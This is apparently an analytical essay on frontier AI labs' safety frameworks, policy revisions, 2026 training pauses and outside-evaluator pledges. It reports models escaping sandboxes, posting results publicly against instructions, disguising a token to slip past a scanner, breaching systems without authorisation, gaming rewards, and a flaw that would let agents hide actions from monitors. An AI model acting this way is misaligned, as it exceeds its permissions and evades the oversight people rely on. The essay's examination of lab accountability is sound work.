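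Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI said their safeguards might depend on what other companies did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* and announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

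Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three labs published some version of this exception. They may have copied one another, or their lawyers and executives may have separately noticed the same problem. Either way, a lab that publishes an exception makes it easier for its rivals to publish one, and the same is true of safeguards.

OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The promise to tell the public is valuable because people would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the other conditions hold.

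The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if one lab releases an unguarded model and 12 percent if two labs do. A lab whose rival has already released such a model adds only 2 percentage points by following, and may say that this increase is not meaningful. If both labs release at about the same time, each expecting the other to go ahead, both can make this argument, and each can claim to have added only 2 percentage points to a total risk of 12 percent.

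Anthropic makes this kind of argument harder to use quietly. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report containing the argument. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These are real hurdles, but the decision remains inside the company.

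In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. The charter suggests that a typical trigger for the commitment would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

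The two OpenAI clauses don't conflict as written, since the charter applies to a careful rival and the 2025 update to a careless one. The charter clause is far more ambitious, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing, while the 2025 clause lets it relax its own requirements and continue. But OpenAI left the details of any assistance to "case-by-case agreements", and it would judge whether a rival was close enough to AGI and shared the right values. Companies rarely agree that a competitor's values are at least as good as their own, and OpenAI's investors would have a lot to lose if it did. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the charter clause.

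Clauses about rivals can also make a lab more careful. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match or exceed a competitor's safety measure if it has strong evidence that the measure is significantly better than Anthropic's own and that it could do the same at similar cost. It does not promise to delay a model while it catches up. This is the closest any of these frameworks comes to requiring a lab to copy its rivals' safety measures. It also gives rivals a reason to demonstrate their safeguards as well as announce them, since Anthropic can claim to lack strong evidence about a measure that nobody outside the rival company has seen.

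### Revising a plan when it starts to bind

Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. The changes below are among the most important.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers more testing, instead of stronger safeguards; Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Looser on copying, stricter on research |
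| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it reaches the current one | Looser |
| May 2025 | The security standard for the third safety level no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the unilateral pause and adds public safety goals and Risk Reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
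| July 2026 | Anthropic won't count the research threshold as met if overall progress is constant or slowing, however much AI is contributing; it must disclose when it redacts a report | Looser on the threshold, stricter on disclosure |

Some of these changes show why a lab should be able to revise its plan. A lab that could not would spend money and staff time on the wrong dangers. In 2023 Anthropic knew little about how dangerous it would be for a model to copy itself, and set a threshold partly just to have one. A year later it concluded that the abilities it had described did not call for the stronger safeguards. It also dropped detailed testing rules, such as devoting a fixed 1 percent of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities, because new research methods can make such rules obsolete.

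The change of May 2025 is harder to assess. Anthropic's third safety level is a set of safeguards meant to stop people from using a model to make weapons and from stealing the model. On 14 May, Anthropic widened an exception to the safeguards against theft. The exception had covered only a particular group of sophisticated insiders working for hostile states, and it now covered all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the third level for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4.

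Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the danger it was guarding against required large numbers of people to get hold of an unguarded model. It thought this was much more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That may be correct, but a company that had found the original standard too hard to meet in time might argue the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell whether the argument or the difficulty came first. Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had made the change a year earlier, when nothing depended on it.

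Still, the third level is some evidence that a plan can work. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for models that might help people make biological weapons, and it introduced them as a precaution while it was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. People outside the company can try to defeat the classifiers, so they have some direct evidence that Anthropic kept this part of the promise. The promise was also easier to keep than a promise to pause, because Anthropic could add classifiers and still release the model.

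Dropping the duty to pause may also make a lab more candid, by easing the pressure Karnofsky described to find that models were below the thresholds. By November 2026 that duty was gone, and Anthropic declared the research threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for unambiguous data. This fits his account. However, legal caution could explain the candour just as well, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors about serious risks. Anthropic made the declaration in the prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

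Removing the pause may have helped Anthropic be honest about the threshold. A reader of the 2026 policy learns more about the danger but, without the pause, has less reason to expect a particular response.

Anthropic's new reports are informative, by most accounts. Mowshowitz says risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have often revealed things that were alarming or embarrassing to the labs. But he doubts anyone could write a reporting requirement that an unwilling company could not game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework, alongside its voluntary policy, to comply with California law. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework is weaker and contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

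Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and thinks it rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is a fair description of most of the document, but Anthropic could change the earlier versions too. Version 3.0 differs mainly in being much less likely to mislead readers.

A revision deserves more trust if a lab makes it well before any model is near the threshold and cites new evidence about the danger. The 2024 change to the threshold for self-copying meets both conditions better than the 2026 change to the pause, which Anthropic justified largely by the behaviour of rivals. Labs could make late changes more credible by promising that any weaker rule will take effect only after, say, 90 days, or only after an outside reviewer has published an opinion on it. Anthropic currently promises to publish a new version on or before the day it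 takes effect, which may give critics no time to respond before then. A waiting period would still let the company correct its mistakes, but not just before a release.

### Plans for after a catastrophe

Frontier safety frameworks deal mostly with preventing a disaster. In October 2026, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also planning privately for the aftermath of one. The article, carried by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes scenarios in which a large event, most likely a cyberattack, cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a lab's internal tests, or a criminal who finds a new way to use a publicly available model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

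The companies' planning seems to be as much about politics as about repairing the damage. Axios described executives preparing for a public revolt against AI and its leaders, and for attempts by Congress to shut the technology down. They focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives did not expect regulation to pass before a disaster, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would propose after one.

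OpenAI confirmed part of this. A spokesperson told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither the Axios article nor *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, a Tom's Hardware article that drew on it, mentions a published plan from either company, and neither company appears to have released one. The public knows, mostly from unnamed insiders, that some planning exists, but knows almost nothing about what the labs would do.

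Companies in other industries also run such exercises, and they have good reasons to keep some details private. A full plan could show an attacker which systems a lab would shut down first and which it would leave running. But a lab could safely publish who has the authority to switch off a model, how quickly it would warn governments and other labs, whether it would preserve its records for investigators, and who outside the company would have to agree before it restarted the model. California already requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

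A published plan would be most useful after a disaster, when a lab had to decide whether to restart its models. The lab would be under great commercial pressure to do so, and it would know more than anyone else about what had gone wrong. If it had published its conditions for a restart in advance, the public could check whether it followed them. The lab could change the conditions in a private plan during the crisis without outsiders knowing.

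## Withheld models and paused training, 2019 and 2026

An announcement that a lab has withheld a finished model or stopped training a new one should be more convincing than most. If it is true, the lab has given up time and perhaps sales, whereas a lab can announce a new policy without giving up much. But outsiders often hear of a pause only after it has ended, and they can rarely tell how much work stopped or what the lab lost. A lab that calls a model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful.

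### GPT-2

*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. OpenAI withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and released a much smaller version instead. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, and hoped to start a discussion about how researchers should release such models.

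OpenAI had not yet settled on a schedule. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it switched from withholding the full version to what it called a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions and study the risks between releases, while selected research institutions examined the full model. The dates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) and its later update. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

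| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this. The last stage was therefore a contingency plan, and OpenAI carried it out. Anyone could check this by looking at which versions were available to download. Holding the model back also required little sacrifice from OpenAI, which was not selling GPT-2. Much of the burden fell on researchers outside the partnerships, who had to wait almost nine months to study the full model.

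Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the "fanfare". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, spoke of the need to create precedents. The two views are compatible, because a precedent has little use unless others hear about it.

OpenAI's later findings did not settle whether the danger had been real. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no cases of either. This seems to support the critics, but it is also consistent with staged release having worked. Until that day, the public had only had versions up to half the size. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that a determined group could build a similar model.

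Staged release spread a little, with the Allen Institute using it for Grover, its model for generating fake news. Between August and November, however, other developers released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged this but kept to its plan, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then, withholding GPT-2 served that purpose more than it kept a dangerous ability out of circulation.

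Labs still release some models in stages, but the stages now depend on the customer instead of the model's size. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some models to selected partners first, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes. In April 2026, Anthropic went further and said it would not release Mythos publicly because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Gizmodo. GPT-2 may have made such decisions easier to explain, but a model's ability to find serious security flaws is reason enough to restrict access.

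### What the labs paused in 2026

Withholding a model can protect the public from people who would misuse it, but not from harm the model causes while the lab is still training or testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over the following months, the public learned of several pauses in training.

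| What the lab held back | When the public heard | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | 20 July, after the pause | Limited access had returned several weeks earlier |
| OpenAI: some training of models meant for release | 18 August, after a two-week pause | Training had resumed |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | 18 August, during the pause | Restarted on 28 August |
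| Anthropic: hacking tests and some training environments | 31 August, mostly after the pause | Tests and most training had resumed |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 25 September, during the pause | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September, before the planned release | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by December |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause, which was unrelated to Hugging Face and involved an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. During one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on the public website GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked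 the model from using a password-like token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, which kept the scanner from detecting the full token.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of a model's actions instead of judging each one separately. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and failed only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that miss as more severe.

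The model's failure is on record in a public GitHub post, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cited that post, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The only public source on the pause is OpenAI's own account, which doesn't give the pause's dates or cost.

### OpenAI's August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plans. The official's confirmation is outside evidence that OpenAI intended to delay the model, but not of how long it did so.

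Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause. It covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI described this pause in the past tense, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra training and testing jobs that did not yet meet new security rules.

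News reports tended not to distinguish between these. Axios wrote that OpenAI "is pausing some model work", which was true of the largest run but not of the two weeks. The pause was also narrower than some readers may have assumed, since smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products all continued (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate doesn't include the pause, which may have cost far more or far less. The delay was probably a bigger setback than the expense, but OpenAI had not published a schedule for Astra, so nobody outside the company could work out how late the model was.

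The restart is better documented. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the large run resumed on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It also concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, so the August delay was not a response to a false alarm, at least by OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach and the early evidence about Astra. It told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested another motive in Axios' article on the standoff. He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's heads of ethics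 and safety systems had both recently left. OpenAI may have had all of these motives, and outsiders can't tell which was decisive.

### Anthropic's pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. Axios presented the two labs as diverging, with Anthropic, usually the more cautious, continuing without a pause.

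On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some work. It had stopped outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own. It had also paused training for several weeks in "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. By the time of the post, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

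Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause, but it may not have been the second to pause. If "several weeks" means at least three, and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, Anthropic must have paused training in these environments by about 10 August, before OpenAI announced its own two-week pause. In that case, part of Anthropic's training was on hold when it said that no pause on its most capable models was needed. The two statements are compatible, since a lab can keep training a model while it removes the riskiest tasks, but readers who had seen only the first would have misunderstood what Anthropic was doing.

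Anthropic attributed the changes to its own incidents. On 30 July it had reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. These incidents gave Anthropic enough reason to pause even if OpenAI had never paused.

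OpenAI still influenced Anthropic by reporting its own failure. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July prompted it to search its own records. It examined 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents. OpenAI's account also persuaded Anthropic to strengthen the sandbox itself, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed one. Anthropic named the cause itself and had little to gain by crediting a rival, so this is much better evidence of influence than one lab acting after another.

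In its post, Anthropic also disclosed earlier restraint for which it had received no public credit at the time. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

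The freeze did not stop training altogether, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's two weeks. But the freeze suggests that counting announcements will understate how often labs hold back. Anthropic took these measures with no prospect of immediate credit, although it told the public about them when its record was under attack. Outside testers would have noticed the halt to their own evaluations, but the public has only Anthropic's word for the February rollback and the April freeze. Anthropic did not estimate what any of these measures cost.

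### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again after an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more attacks on its own defences.

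OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Abandoning the run is probably a larger sacrifice than a short delay, because the lab loses the benefit of the computing power it has already used. The size of that loss depends on how far the run had got, which OpenAI did not say in the passages that IANS quoted.

News of the pause broke on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presents the two events as parts of one story. OpenAI's own report links the pause to the escape on 20 September. Embarrassment over the government websites may have affected when OpenAI announced the pause, but that is a guess based on the timing. OpenAI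 said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, people who relied on OpenAI's announcements could not know that the pause was over. OpenAI had promised to resume only once it was confident in its safeguards, but had not promised to announce the restart. A lab that announces the start of a pause but not its end can keep getting credit for the pause after training has resumed.

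The length of OpenAI's pause depends on which work is counted. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from 20 September, but OpenAI stopped only one run on that date. If it began the wider pause on the day the public heard of it, most of the affected work stopped for only six days.

OpenAI published some evidence that it had met its conditions. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training offline and using OpenAI's strongest models to attack the new barriers. The attacking agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's maintainers have since published a record of the flaw and released updated versions, so outsiders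 can confirm that the agents found a real flaw.

The repairs to OpenAI's own systems are harder to confirm. Earlier in the year, a trial review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, had found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified this.

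The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from the press. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 1 September, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for being much better at staying within scope. A newer version of a model can evidently be worse in important ways, and OpenAI deserves credit for continuing to test for this and acting on the result.

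OpenAI apparently lost one version and perhaps two months, but not its place in the market, even though shelving a nearly finished product should set a lab back more than other kinds of restraint. GPT-6.2 Astra was available for outside testing by December. The loss was even smaller if OpenAI used what it learned from the failed version in the next one, as it may have done.

### What a pause signals

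A costly signal works only if a careless lab loses more by sending it than a careful one does. Suppose credit is worth 5 to a lab, as in the earlier calculation, and the lab loses 1 for each week without training. Suppose also that a careful lab needs two weeks to fix its safeguards and a careless lab needs eight.

| Type of pause | Careful lab gains | Careless lab gains |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, whatever happens | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
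| Until an outsider confirms the repairs | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Until the lab says it is satisfied | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3, if it says so after two weeks |

A pause of fixed length delays both labs equally, so it can't distinguish them. A pause that lasts until the safeguards work can, but only if someone other than the lab decides whether they work. OpenAI's September pause had conditions of this kind, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

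Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praised the August pause. Axios quotes her view that pacing means labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for labs to verify their own models' behavior. Either could lead even a well-meaning lab to end such an effort too early.

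A pause is also an ambiguous sign of care because labs usually pause after something has gone wrong. A lab might never pause because its safeguards are excellent or because it never looks for problems. Anthropic's monitors missed the three incidents it reported in July, and it found them only by reviewing old records. Credit for a pause should therefore also depend on how the lab found the problem and whether its rivals have searched as hard.

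OpenAI's August announcement earned some credit from people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this", according to tbreak, but cautioned that the details and follow-through would matter. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called it "the case for safety by press release" and asked whether voluntary safeguards can work without government oversight. Her criticism applies better to the two-week pause, which ended before outsiders could examine it, than to the large training run, for which OpenAI at least published a restart date.

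### Whether rivals followed

The clearest case of one lab copying another in 2026 was Anthropic's search of its records, which it carried out because OpenAI had found a problem. Anthropic encouraged other labs to search theirs too. This fits the earlier prediction that labs copy easy measures more readily than burdensome ones, since searching old test logs takes staff and computing power but doesn't delay the next model.

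The common cause explains the pauses better than imitation does. Axios reported in August that every major lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents. Labs that discover similar faults within a few weeks of one another are likely to stop similar work, whether or not they read one another's announcements. OpenAI's example may still have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its pause, because a lab that admitted to pausing no longer looked like the only one with a problem. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) discussed the two together.

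According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Outsiders could not tell how long Meta had waited or what it had fixed, so they could not easily judge whether labs' own delays make a common rule unnecessary. There is also no clear sign that Meta was following OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company has its own reasons to delay a model that is not ready.

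Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from its own pause. It said that a company can decide alone to put safety before speed, but that pacing across the industry requires coordination that others can verify. It wanted the industry to adopt a lawful way to coordinate as soon as possible. The request makes sense if pausing is a prisoner's dilemma, since a lab that stops alone mainly gives its rivals time to catch up.

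### Restraint as advertising

The suspicion that met GPT-2 is more serious in 2026 because the labs have much more to sell. When OpenAI announced its August pause, both it and Anthropic were preparing to offer shares to the public. Investors may be attracted to a lab that says its model is too good at hacking to release on schedule.

OpenAI's posts give this suspicion some support. *Path to Astra* explained the delay and the new safeguards, but it also reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, had found and used two unknown flaws in another test, and had broken through a well-protected browser. OpenAI said it would at first offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, which is prudent but also makes them sound exclusive. Its July account of the misbehaving long-running model mentioned that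 the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

OpenAI disclosed that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests that imitated the conditions before the Hugging Face breach. Its new model, Astra, did so in none of them. The tests ran without the safeguards that customers get. The comparison may be entirely accurate, but by admitting the earlier model's failures, OpenAI also gave customers a reason to upgrade.

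The advertising theory explains some announcements much better than others. Businesses will pay for a model that is good at finding security flaws, but few want an agent that ignores its instructions. The escape on 20 September and the reported failure of GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its authorised scope are bad for sales, even if they also suggest that the models are resourceful. OpenAI's warnings to more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents are even worse for sales, so the desire for publicity was probably not its only reason for disclosing these events.

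A safety announcement can be true even if it is also good advertising. *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, from the newsletter mtslive, compares the August pause with the withholding of GPT-2 and a seven-month delay to GPT-4, and says OpenAI had never before stopped training unilaterally for safety reasons. If that is right, the pause was a new and probably more expensive step for OpenAI, even if it also brought publicity.

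A lab that wanted people to take its restraint seriously could publish the start and end dates of each pause, the amount of computing power that sat idle, and the original planned release date. It could also announce the restart on the day it happened and leave the benchmark scores for the system card.

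## The outside-evaluator pledges of autumn 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, each decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. In September both promised closer scrutiny by embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems. Because OpenAI made its pledge on the same day as Anthropic and openly in reply, the two pledges are the clearest test so far of whether labs imitate each other. Both companies have since published enough for outsiders to compare what they did.

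### Two pledges on 12 September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He was worried by AI's growing ability to build its own successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. The first step of his plan was for every frontier lab to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how the lab trains its models and how the finished models behave. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote.

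Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, which it could do on its own, but the rest of the plan was a proposal because it depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He conceded that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* raised a similar doubt about whether antitrust enforcers would let rivals slow down together.

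Evaluators come first in the plan because a limit on speed does little if nobody can tell who is keeping to it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. In the stag hunt described earlier, a trustworthy evaluator inside a rival lab would make a lab more confident that its rival is cooperating. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but unlike those supervisors, they have no regulator's powers to call on, and the lab can presumably ask them to leave.

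Altman answered on X the same day. In his post, reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026), he called having "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a "great idea" and added, "we will do the same". He promised more details soon.

It is unclear how much Altman's "the same" covered. Amodei, in his post on X, promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. A reader could fairly take Altman to be promising all of this, although he didn't mention permanence or publication, gave no date and named no evaluator.

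Both promises were voluntary commitments, and Altman's post neither required OpenAI to give anything up nor bound it to follow through. OpenAI still got credit for it. The Business Times reported that the leaders of the biggest AI companies now thought it was time to slow down, and presented Altman's pledge alongside Amodei's.

The post is unusually direct evidence of imitation, because Altman named Amodei, endorsed his idea and used his phrase. But Altman also wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Both companies were under pressure from the summer's incidents, and three days earlier an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's announcement probably determined when OpenAI made its promise and how Altman worded it, but OpenAI might have made a similar promise later without it.

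Outside access also predated the pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In September, Anthropic added a promise to give evaluators ongoing access and show them roughly what an employee would see.

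### The White House Accord

On 29 September, before either company had published its terms, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons;
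2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. No one can penalise a company that ignores it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

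The accord overlaps with the September pledges mainly in its third layer, which requires much less than they do. An auditor needs some access to judge whether a company's controls work, but the accord does not mention employee-like access, a permanent presence or a right to publish. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and testing method. A company could comply by paying a consultant to inspect its controls for two weeks and report privately to the board. Such an audit might achieve as little as outside certification seems to have achieved in the chemical industry.

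The accord does have two advantages over the pledges. It covers six companies instead of two, and it assigns a board committee to see that the company deals with the auditor's findings. The committee matters because an evaluator who can only publish may embarrass a lab without changing how it operates.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with alignment colleagues.

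METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how Anthropic designs its models. METR may tell the public that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms are close to what Amodei promised, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have offered them immediately. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published a proposal that developers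 allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about any limits on access.

Amodei's essay may have helped METR in those talks. He had publicly promised that evaluators could publish without editorial control, so Anthropic would have looked bad if METR had walked away over that point. Stein-Perlman expected announcements to lead to this sort of follow-through. The bad publicity from the Reuters report, or METR's skill at negotiating, could equally explain why Anthropic made concessions.

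METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. The company is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Can it publish? | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | Yes, after redactions it can publicly dispute | None named |
| Highest | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see | Yes, on similar terms to the middle tier | METR |

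SecureBio is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio concludes that Anthropic has understated the danger, Anthropic can stop it from publishing that finding. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. The headline about employee-level access therefore describes only one of Anthropic's evaluators.

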